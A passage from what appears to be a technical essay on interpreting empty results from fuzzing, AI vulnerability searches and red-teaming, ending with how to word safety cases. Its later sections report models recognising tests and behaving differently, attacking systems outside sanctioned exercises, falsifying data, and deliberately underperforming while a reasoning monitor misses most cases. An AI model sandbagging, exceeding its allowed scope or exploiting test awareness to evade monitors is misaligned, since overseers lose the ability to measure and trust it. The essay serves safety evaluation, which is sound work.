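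The Gumbel-tail method's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would be too low half the time. The Gumbel-tail method is therefore more cautious than an unbiased method, but a developer who relied on it would still underestimate the worst prompt about one time in three.

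Some of the errors were very large. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual prompt can change its slope.

In a smaller, more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. Three times out of four, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work, because many small probabilities add up.

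These forecasts extended to at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set contained, whereas a popular model receives billions of requests. The test prompts and the later ones also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their requests, so the forecasts, like the rule of three, assume that the tests resemble actual use.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next use fails in a way testers haven't seen before. The bound stays valid whenever the testers decide to stop. The paper tests it on 4,961 recorded coding sessions, drawing 3,000 at random in each of 1,000 simulated evaluations. Because the full set is known, the true chance of an unseen kind of failure can be calculated exactly and compared with the bound. Here too, the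 sample is drawn by design from the same population it is meant to represent.

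## Fuzzing that finds no bug, and what a stronger search then finds

The bounds for clean random tests assume that earlier results don't affect which input comes next. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they find more bugs that way. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, starts from sample inputs called seeds. It repeatedly changes a seed at random, runs the program on the result, and adds that input to the seeds if it made the program take a new path through the code. Engineers often add AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes a program crash when it misuses memory.

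Fuzzing has no natural end, so someone has to decide when a run without crashes has gone on long enough. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. The company's researchers relied mostly on experience.

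### Behaviours seen exactly once

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of rainforest insects. Each input is an insect, and its path through the program is its species. The next insect may well belong to a new species if many species have turned up only once, but a new species is unlikely to appear soon if nearly every insect belongs to one that has turned up many times.

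Böhme estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs, and 40 behaviours have appeared exactly once. The estimate is 40/1,000,000, or about one new behaviour in every 25,000 inputs.

This works because 40 of the million inputs showed a behaviour that appeared only once. An input picked at random from the million therefore has a 40 in a million chance of showing a behaviour that none of the other 999,999 showed. If the inputs are independent, the next input has nearly the same chance of showing a behaviour that none of the million before it showed.

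A bug that the fuzzer hasn't triggered yet would also be a new behaviour. The chance that the next input exposes such a bug, which Böhme calls the residual risk, therefore can't be higher than the chance of any new behaviour. For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a smaller upper limit here, 3 in a million. The species estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it measures how quickly the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour.

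Böhme also estimates the number of paths the fuzzer has yet to find as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of paths seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The table shows both estimates for AFL running on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images.

| Running time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Chance of a new path on the next input | Estimated paths still to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
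| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 1,427 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 107 |

AFL ran for a week without a crash, so we can compare the estimates in the last column with the number of paths it later found. It found about 450 new paths after the first 12 hours, about 300 of them after the first 24. The 12-hour estimate was about three times too high, and the 24-hour estimate was almost three times too low.

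### The estimate covers one searcher

Böhme notes that these figures hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its seeds. The program mentioned earlier fails only when one input equals a hash of two others. This fault adds practically nothing to the fuzzer's residual risk, but someone who reads the source code can compute the hash and trigger the fault on the first attempt.

A fuzzer can't trigger some faults at all. Böhme's example is an Android app that fails when the battery is low, tested by a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage* (2023) that deciding exactly which code a fuzzer can reach would solve the general problem of software verification. A low estimate can also mean that the fuzzer is stuck. If all of a million inputs fail the program's first format check in the same way, no behaviour has appeared exactly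 once, so the estimate is zero even though none of the code after the check has run.

The fuzzer also has to detect a violation when it triggers one. AddressSanitizer detects memory errors, but if an input gives a user administrator privileges without causing a crash, the fuzzer treats the run as normal. Böhme therefore interprets residual risk, for a security assessor, as the chance that an attacker succeeds with a similar or weaker fuzzer and similar or fewer resources.

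### Fuzzers that adapt

Saving promising inputs makes later discoveries more likely. Suppose a program checks four bytes one after another, and each correct byte leads to new code. Random guessing takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average to get all four right. A fuzzer that keeps each partial success, and always changes the right byte next, takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024. Its chance of passing all the checks on the next attempt starts at 1 in 4.3 billion and rises to 1 in 256 once it has the first three bytes. An estimate of that chance based mostly on early inputs will therefore be far too low.

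After ten minutes of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method forecast 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the way AFL adapts.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, conclude that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially underestimate the risk for adaptive ones. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop a campaign that should run orders of magnitude longer. The researchers propose new estimators to correct this.

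For fuzzers that don't adapt, the estimate is usually too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain that when each block of code counts as a behaviour, one input can show hundreds of new behaviours at once. In their example, four blocks have appeared exactly once after 99 inputs, which gives an estimate of 0.04. The 100th input then enters a long unexplored branch, the count rises to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one such block. There are three of these, so their estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to about a fifth of its original size.

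When tested on a fuzzer that adapts, the Reset estimator was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. The Mean Local estimator, which averages separate estimates for each seed, was about 70 times too high. Counting inputs instead of blocks reduced that to about 33 times. A cautious engineer should choose an estimate that errs on the high side, but one that is wrong by a factor of 33 can support only rough decisions.

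### FFmpeg and the frame with 65,536 slices

Most major video services use the FFmpeg library, which researchers have fuzzed heavily for years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model the company had not released to the public, found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the affected line of code five million times without catching the problem.

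*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the fault. H.264 video divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table can store numbers from 0 to 65,535, where 65,535 means "no slice". But the slice counter has no such limit, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a position outside the picture as part of that slice and writes outside the memory it should use.

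An input can make the program run a faulty line without triggering the fault, which happens only when the data have certain values. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, and evidently none of the tools' five million runs of the line involved enough slices to trigger the fault.

Coverage measures only whether inputs reach a line, so it does little to help a fuzzer trigger this fault. Decoding a frame with 60,000 slices can run the same lines as decoding one with 200. AFL also records roughly how often each step runs, but its highest category is "128 times or more", so the larger frame wouldn't register as progress. Even if every slice had a 99% chance of being followed by another, the probability of a frame reaching 65,536 slices would be about 10^-286, so five billion more such runs would almost certainly have missed the fault too.

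We also can't use the five million as the number of trials in the rule of three. That figure counts how often the line ran, and a single video can run the same line many times.

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the source code and a running copy of the program, and asked it to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis and runs the program to test it. A searcher that notices the counter can exceed the table's limit can work out directly which input would make it do so. Over several hundred runs on FFmpeg, costing roughly $10,000, the model also found several other important vulnerabilities.

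The earlier tests are still reasonable evidence that ordinary videos don't trigger this flaw, but they were poor evidence about attackers, who can build any frame they like. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw, but we know only that nobody had reported it. An attacker who found it would have had a reason to keep quiet. The flaw isn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues expect it would be difficult to turn into a working attack. Anthropic picked this example to illustrate the model's abilities, so it shows that such flaws can survive heavy fuzzing but not that they are common.

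### What the same model found in curl

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. Its developers had fuzzed it for years, and in the months before Mythos examined it, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes. In May 2026 Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl's 178,000 lines of code. The maintainers, led by Daniel Stenberg, confirmed one of them, with low severity. Mythos found no memory errors.

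Later searches make it doubtful that the searches before this near-empty result had removed most of what a strong searcher could find, though the result alone suggests they had. AISLE (2026), a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reports that researchers sent curl a flood of reports after Stenberg announced the May result. A later release carried 18 published vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

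According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), Stenberg wrote on 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports.

| Date (2026) | Searcher | Vulnerabilities reported | Confirmed by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos | 5 | 1 |
| 24 August | Mythos and Codex Security | 0 | 0 |
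| 24–27 August | AISLE | 29 | 6 within days |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 |

Fort works for AISLE and has a stake in this comparison, but curl's maintainers decided which reports were real. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) also credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person has found. The new reports came only days after the empty result, so changes to the code are unlikely to explain all six.

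Five of the six were errors in security rules, such as a way to bypass a restriction on cookies. Such errors don't always cause a crash, so a fuzzer that relies on crashes to detect bugs could trigger one and record nothing. The sixth was a memory error in which curl used memory it had already freed.

All 12 confirmed vulnerabilities in the table were of low severity. That is some evidence that years of testing had removed the more serious flaws that these searchers could recognise. It doesn't support a claim that curl has no vulnerabilities, or that nobody can find a serious one.

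The November figures also depend on what counts as a vulnerability. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers classed 36 of the 45 findings as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. Another was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The project had also raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability, so a falling count could reflect stricter rules as well as safer code.

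### Null results go out of date

A null result, or even a checked proof, applies only to the version of the code examined. The mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when developers reorganised the code in 2010. A perfect search for vulnerabilities there in 2009 would have found none, and its result would have been out of date a year later.

Unlike a proof, a null result also loses value when better searchers appear. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. It grades the worst crash from each run on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is complete control of the program. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 produced only one crash above grade 2. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched programs. So when Opus 4.6 found nothing, that was weak evidence about what attackers could do with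 a model like Mythos Preview.

Even the same searcher can succeed on one run and fail on others. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so a report that "Mythos found nothing" needs to include the number of runs.

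A report of a null result should therefore give the date and describe the searcher. For a fuzzer, the description should include the program version, the seeds, the number of inputs and the kinds of failure it could detect. For an AI model, it should include the exact model, its instructions and tools, and how much it ran. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has officially stated which model OSS Scanner uses or how often it repeats its scans, so an empty report from that service would be hard to interpret later. A full description could help attackers by showing what the defender hasn't tried, but a developer can give the details to reviewers in confidence.

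On 24 August 2026, Mythos and Codex Security found no more vulnerabilities in curl. That statement is still accurate because it is limited to those two tools and that date. The broader claim that AI tools could find no more vulnerabilities in curl was out of date the same day, when AISLE reported the first three of the six it found.

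## What a red team's empty result shows about a language model

A fuzzer can treat a crash as a failure, but a language model can do harm without crashing, so people have to decide what to look for and what counts as finding it. Suppose a red team spends a month trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack and never succeeds. The developer would like to conclude that the model won't give attackers this help. That conclusion needs four premises:

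1. The team looked for this harm.
2. If some approach could produce the harm, the team would have found one.
3. The team would have recognised the harm when it appeared.
4. The team searched at least as well as real attackers will.

If any premise is false, the model may still be safe, but the empty result gives much less reason to think so. Even if each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

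### What the instructions asked for

A team mostly looks for what its instructions mention. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, of which 38 used human attackers and 190 were automated. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, such as their length, the harms they named and whether they gave examples. Some asked for any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Two teams that both report testing a model for "dangerous advice" may therefore have looked for very different things.

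The researchers then measured how much the wording of the instructions matters. They took five sets of real instructions from industry and academic organisations and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed one added a specific way of causing it. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each set and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

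| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / in some detail / in most detail | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Instructions with examples did about 1.5 times as well as those without. If the same ratio held for a rare harm, a team without examples would need about 1.5 times as many attacks to have the same chance of finding it. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

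The attackers were language models, so human red-teamers may respond differently. The effects of examples and definitions are also uncertain, because these features varied only between the five original sets, which differed in other ways too. The main patterns did reappear when a stronger commercial model wrote the attacks.

A high success rate doesn't show that a red team tested the harm that matters most. On GLM-5.2, one of the better-defended targets, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, and 5.3% succeeded when they named a specific severe harm. Under the broad instructions, any physical harm counted as a success, including easier ones, so a team could report dozens of successes without ever trying the harm that a safety case is about. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions never covered.

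### Measuring an empty campaign in bits

Whether the team would have found the harm is a question about probabilities, and Kaur gives a way to calculate with them. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. A campaign that finds nothing then carries

|log₂((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))| bits of evidence.

The fraction is the likelihood ratio from the discussion of random tests, applied to whole campaigns instead of single prompts. When q₁ is larger than q₀, each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

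Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. The campaign then produces an empty result 10% of the time on an unsafe model and 90% of the time on an acceptable one, a ratio of 1/9, or 3.17 bits. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, an acceptable model produces an empty result only 15% of the time, and the ratio is 2/3, or 0.58 bits. The last column of the table is calculated from a 50% probability, before the campaign, that the model is unsafe.

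| q₁ | q₀ | Empty campaigns | Bits | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 0 | 50% |

These rates are illustrative. A campaign might have a q₀ of 0.85 if it counted minor lapses, such as a rude reply, that nearly every model commits under pressure. Its attackers would look impressive because they would almost always find something. But if they found nothing, the most likely explanation would be bad luck, whichever kind of model they had tested. Kaur therefore objects to judging a red team by its attack success rate, which provides no information about q₀.

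A red-team campaign that distinguishes well between unsafe and acceptable models can replace a great deal of routine testing. If an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000, a tester using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to get 3.17 bits of evidence.

The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains hundreds of prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, is following one line of attack, and if the underlying idea is wrong, all hundred are likely to fail. Also, q₁ already describes the chance that the campaign as a whole succeeds. Counting the hundred prompts as separate trials would turn 3.17 bits into 317 and divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about 10^95. A second trial requires a different person to start from the beginning without the first person's notes,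 or an automated attacker to restart with a new random seed and no memory of the earlier run.

### Testing the red team on a model with a known fault

To estimate q₁, a developer can try the campaign on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. The hidden violations in SoundnessBench served as positive controls for neural network verifiers. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that rate, nobody can tell how strongly an empty result supports a safety claim.

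A developer could run a control as follows:

1. Prepare one model that has the fault and one that is acceptable as far as anyone can tell. Make both as similar as possible to the model under test.
2. Write down what will count as finding the fault.
3. Give each model to several separate teams with the same instructions, tools and time, and don't tell them which model they have.
4. Use the share of teams that find the fault in the faulty model to estimate q₁, and the share that report it in the acceptable one to estimate q₀.

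Suppose ten out of ten teams find the fault in the faulty model, and none of another ten reports it in the acceptable one. With only ten trials each, the 95% bounds are at least 74% for q₁ and at most 26% for q₀. Both bounds hold together with only 90% confidence. At those limits, an empty campaign on the target provides about 1.5 bits of evidence that it is safe and lowers a 50% probability that it is unsafe to 26%. Treating the observed rates as exact, with q₁ equal to 1 and q₀ equal to 0, would wrongly imply that a single empty campaign proves the target safe.

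How hard the fault is to find matters as much as the number of teams. A model without safety training may answer almost every harmful request, so finding harm in it shows that the team's tools work, but not that the team could find a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances. A better control is a model with a fault about as hard to find as the one the developer is worried about, but such a model is hard to build when nobody knows what that fault would look like.

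An earlier model can also serve as a control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on its tests of the new model, describes a test in which a model works on very hard hacking exercises and can cheat by attacking a planted service outside its assignment. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's zero is stronger evidence because the same test often detected attacks by its predecessor. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services in unusual exercises, so the result is limited evidence about other boundaries.

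### Recognising a success

A grader that misses harmful answers weakens an empty result just as it weakens a clean run of random tests. A grader that flags too many harmless answers can also mislead. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red team that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that pattern-matching graders catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies.

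Suppose 10 out of 10,000 attempts succeed. A grader that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies would flag nine of the successes, along with about 2,997 harmless replies. A reviewer who checks the first hundred flagged replies, sees only false positives and dismisses the rest will probably report that the team found nothing.

A strict definition of a successful attack also makes an empty result easier to obtain, and a reader who sees only "no successful attacks" can't tell how close the attackers came.

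### Reports of red-team effort

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming at Anthropic in unusual detail. Participants tested classifiers that monitor conversations with a language model and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They received eight target questions and looked for a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards) that would work on all eight. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. The largest reward was $35,000.

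| Version of the safeguards | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier reading questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 1,736 hours on the final system. They don't report how many people took part or how many worked independently, so a reader can't count the campaigns or use Kaur's formula.

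An attack that worked on five questions wouldn't count as high-risk, although a real attacker might need only one answer. OpenAI argues that single answers matter less in biology and chemistry because an attacker would probably need repeated help with many steps. That is plausible for a novice, but an expert who is stuck on one step may need much less help.

The zero for the final system is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. In 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, attackers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, and none about 32% of the time. The fall from 13 high-risk vulnerabilities to one is somewhat stronger evidence, since the old rate would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Both calculations are rough because they treat attempts as independent. The researchers also replaced half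 the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

None of the 569,000 attempts in the reward programme broke the two-stage system on all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The final system received only about a third as many attempts as the two-stage system. The previous generation's design had also seemed promising in its original tests, before more testing exposed the 13 vulnerabilities.

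### Are real attackers better?

Even a large red team may put in far fewer hours than attackers can. As a rough guide, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system that has withstood 1,736 hours of attack an even chance of withstanding another 1,736 hours of the same kind. If 1,736 people each attacked it for an hour, they could reach that total in one evening. Attackers can also share what they learn and return with better tools, so an empty result becomes less informative over time.

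A red team may accomplish much more in an hour than an ordinary attacker could, because it can have information that the attacker lacks. OpenAI let its in-house red team see the rules behind its safeguards and GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Outside teams learned which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

OpenAI measures part of its in-house effort in computing time, about 200,000 hours on a standard type of AI chip. This covers only the computing used by the model under attack, so the whole effort was larger. Readers can't work out from this figure how many different approaches the attackers tried, or how often the same search would find a known fault.

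Four outside organisations also tested Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, and it added defences against them. These results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI may have found its jailbreaks earlier, or they may not have met the criteria for the outside teams, which required an attack to leave the model able to do useful work. Still, someone who had seen only the four outside reports would have had too favourable a picture of the model's development.

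### Models that recognise a test

The conclusion can still be wrong when all four premises are true of the team, if the model behaves better during the test than in use. A program handles a fuzzer's input the same way as any other user's unless someone has written it to do otherwise, but a language model may infer from the details of a task that it is being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best. The researchers asked the models directly, with questions selected to bring out each model's ability, so the scores don't show how often a model considers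 unprompted whether it is being tested, or how often it acts on its conclusion.

System cards from 2026 show that models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and found that its reasoning mentioned being under test in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a leading model because of test awareness.

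A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always put into words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced test awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence from an empty result. In the campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, if an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising the test, and behaves exactly like an acceptable model when it does, the chance of finding harm in it falls from 0.9 to 0.5. An empty result then provides 0.85 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

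Whether more campaigns help depends on why the model recognises them as tests. If it has an independent 50% chance of recognising each one, five empty campaigns carry about 4.2 bits. If there is instead a 50% chance that it can recognise every campaign of this kind, a thousand empty campaigns carry no more than one bit, because a model that always recognises them passes them all. Kaur notes more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is under test, the results can't contain more information than that strategy reveals. If the control model is worse at recognising tests than the target, a positive control won't expose the problem, and the measured q₁ will be too high.

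Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. It may misbehave because it treats everything in the test as unreal. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which an internet connection seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The possibility that the environment was simulated often came up in its reasoning, but the institute could not yet tell how far this influenced its actions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues for reporting the different kinds of awareness separately because they affect behaviour differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, makes a similar recommendation for safety claims based on benchmarks.

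OpenAI made a partial check by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Without the tasks in which either model voiced this awareness, the difference was about 57%, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness still could.

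### Models that underperform on purpose

Red teams also test whether a model can do something dangerous. In these tests, a model can produce an empty result by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The team would then miss the capability no matter how well it chose its tasks.

OpenAI tested whether it would notice a model deliberately underperforming. It told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the share of correct answers fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It also told the model to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read the model's reasoning then detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate failures on these questions, and none on a set of programming tasks.

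This works as a positive control for the monitor, but a control result from one model may not hold for the next. When GPT-5.6 Sol followed the same instructions on the knowledge questions, the monitor caught nearly every case. A developer who had checked the monitor only on Sol would have had good reason to trust it but would have been wrong about the next model.

The experiment shows that failing to detect sandbagging in Astra would be weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions to underperform, so the experiment doesn't show that it does so of its own accord.

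### The case for counting a strong campaign as evidence

Red-teaming still has value. Kaur argues that the limits on testing for rare harms are an objection only to undiscriminating red-teaming. A skilled attacker deliberately searches for rare failures instead of waiting for random prompts to trigger them. With the illustrative rates of 0.9 and 0.1, three independent campaigns that found no violation would divide the odds that a model is unsafe by 729, reducing a 50% probability to 0.14%.

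That figure is too optimistic, because campaigns tend to share blind spots. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model either has a fault that none of the three campaigns could find or recognises all of them as tests. The probability that the model is unsafe then falls from 50% only to about 9%, and more campaigns of the same kind would barely reduce it further. Using different people, methods and instructions, or tests that look more like real use, can make a shared blind spot less likely, so a developer gains more from one new kind of campaign than from ten repeats of an old one.

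A fall from 50% to 9% is still substantial, and much larger than the fall to 44% in the earlier example of 520 clean tests for a failure rate of one in 1,000. The red team's advantage depends on it having found the fault nine times out of ten in a comparable model, a rate the developer has to measure.

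## How to state search results in a safety case

Even a well-designed search can mislead if the developer describes it badly. The people who decide whether to release a system may never see the test logs, so they rely on the wording of the safety case to learn what a search covered and what it did not rule out.

### How a search enters the argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a safety case four components: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise tie the claim of acceptable safety to a given context. A search that finds no violation also has a scope, usually narrower than that of the claim it is meant to support.

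Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine an example about cyberattacks. They use Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and challenging them. The main claim is that deploying an AI system doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk, and it rests on two narrower claims:

- Even without safeguards, the system would not make conventional attackers more capable "in any realistic setting".
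- The system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

Both claims say that something doesn't exist, so much of the evidence will come from searches that found nothing. Suppose evaluators give the model 40 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, and all 400 attempts fail. To conclude that the model wouldn't help attackers in any realistic setting, the writer has to add that real attacks are at least as hard as the exercises, that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability, and that a model that can't finish an exercise can't help a person finish one. Each premise belongs in the safety case as a separate claim that a reviewer can dispute.

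OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports caution about the second premise, because it treats a one-time attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. Under that policy, the 400 failures would support the argument but couldn't settle it.

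### The defeaters that an incomplete search brings

Some reasons for doubt, called defeaters, apply to almost every search that ends without a violation, so a writer can list them before the search begins.

| Defeater | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| The violation is outside the area searched. | a proof that covers the rest, or a narrower claim |
| The search stopped too early. | the cause of each "unknown", and a longer or different search |
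| The tool or grader missed a violation in front of it. | a checked certificate, or a positive control |
| The property checked is weaker than the property claimed. | an independent review of the specification, with examples it must reject |
| The system in use differs from the system searched. | matching versions, hardware and settings, and monitoring in use |
| An attacker will search better, or later. | a comparison with the attacker's resources, and a date for repeating the search |

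A checked proof answers the first three questions and the last, but only for the property and system it describes. It leaves the fourth and fifth open, and Philipp's and Murray's examples of valid proofs and false conclusions came from those two.

Each defeater needs a record of what happened to it. For a fuzzer that notices only crashes, an entry might read as follows:

- **Doubt:** An input could give an ordinary user administrator rights without causing a crash.
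- **Claim affected:** No input lets a user gain extra rights.
- **Response:** Engineers added a check that stops the program when a user's rights change, then repeated the 72-hour run. It found no violation.
- **What remains:** The check doesn't cover plug-ins. The release manager accepts this risk until the next version, which will remove them.

Without the last line, a reader would think that the response had resolved the whole doubt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes Assurance 2.0 as having a positive view, a negative view and a view of residual risk and confidence. It also proposes that the decision-maker write down what they personally don't understand about the system and whether it matters. This is useful when AI tools write parts of the case, since a text can be coherent without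 anyone at the company understanding it.

A large case can have more defeaters than a team has time to investigate. Barrett and colleagues suggest ordering them by how much each doubt would lower confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. They also recommend critics from outside the company whose explicit task is to find flaws in the case.

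The search for defeaters is itself incomplete. "No open defeaters" means only that the reviewers have no unanswered doubts. A developer can test the reviewers by planting errors for them to find. Philipp similarly planted defects in the process that produced the verified proof checkers. The checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the working rules let defects through in six places. Philipp fixed these gaps and measured again.

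### A ladder of claims

The table gives wording for six kinds of result and the details a reader needs to check it. A confirmed violation isn't on the ladder, because it refutes the property.

| Result | Wording it permits | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, with a checked certificate | "The property holds for version V under specification S, assuming the listed components work." | checker and version, specification, everything still trusted |
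| Proved by an unchecked tool | "Tool T reports that the property holds. Nobody has checked its proof." | tool version and settings, known bugs, treatment of rounding |
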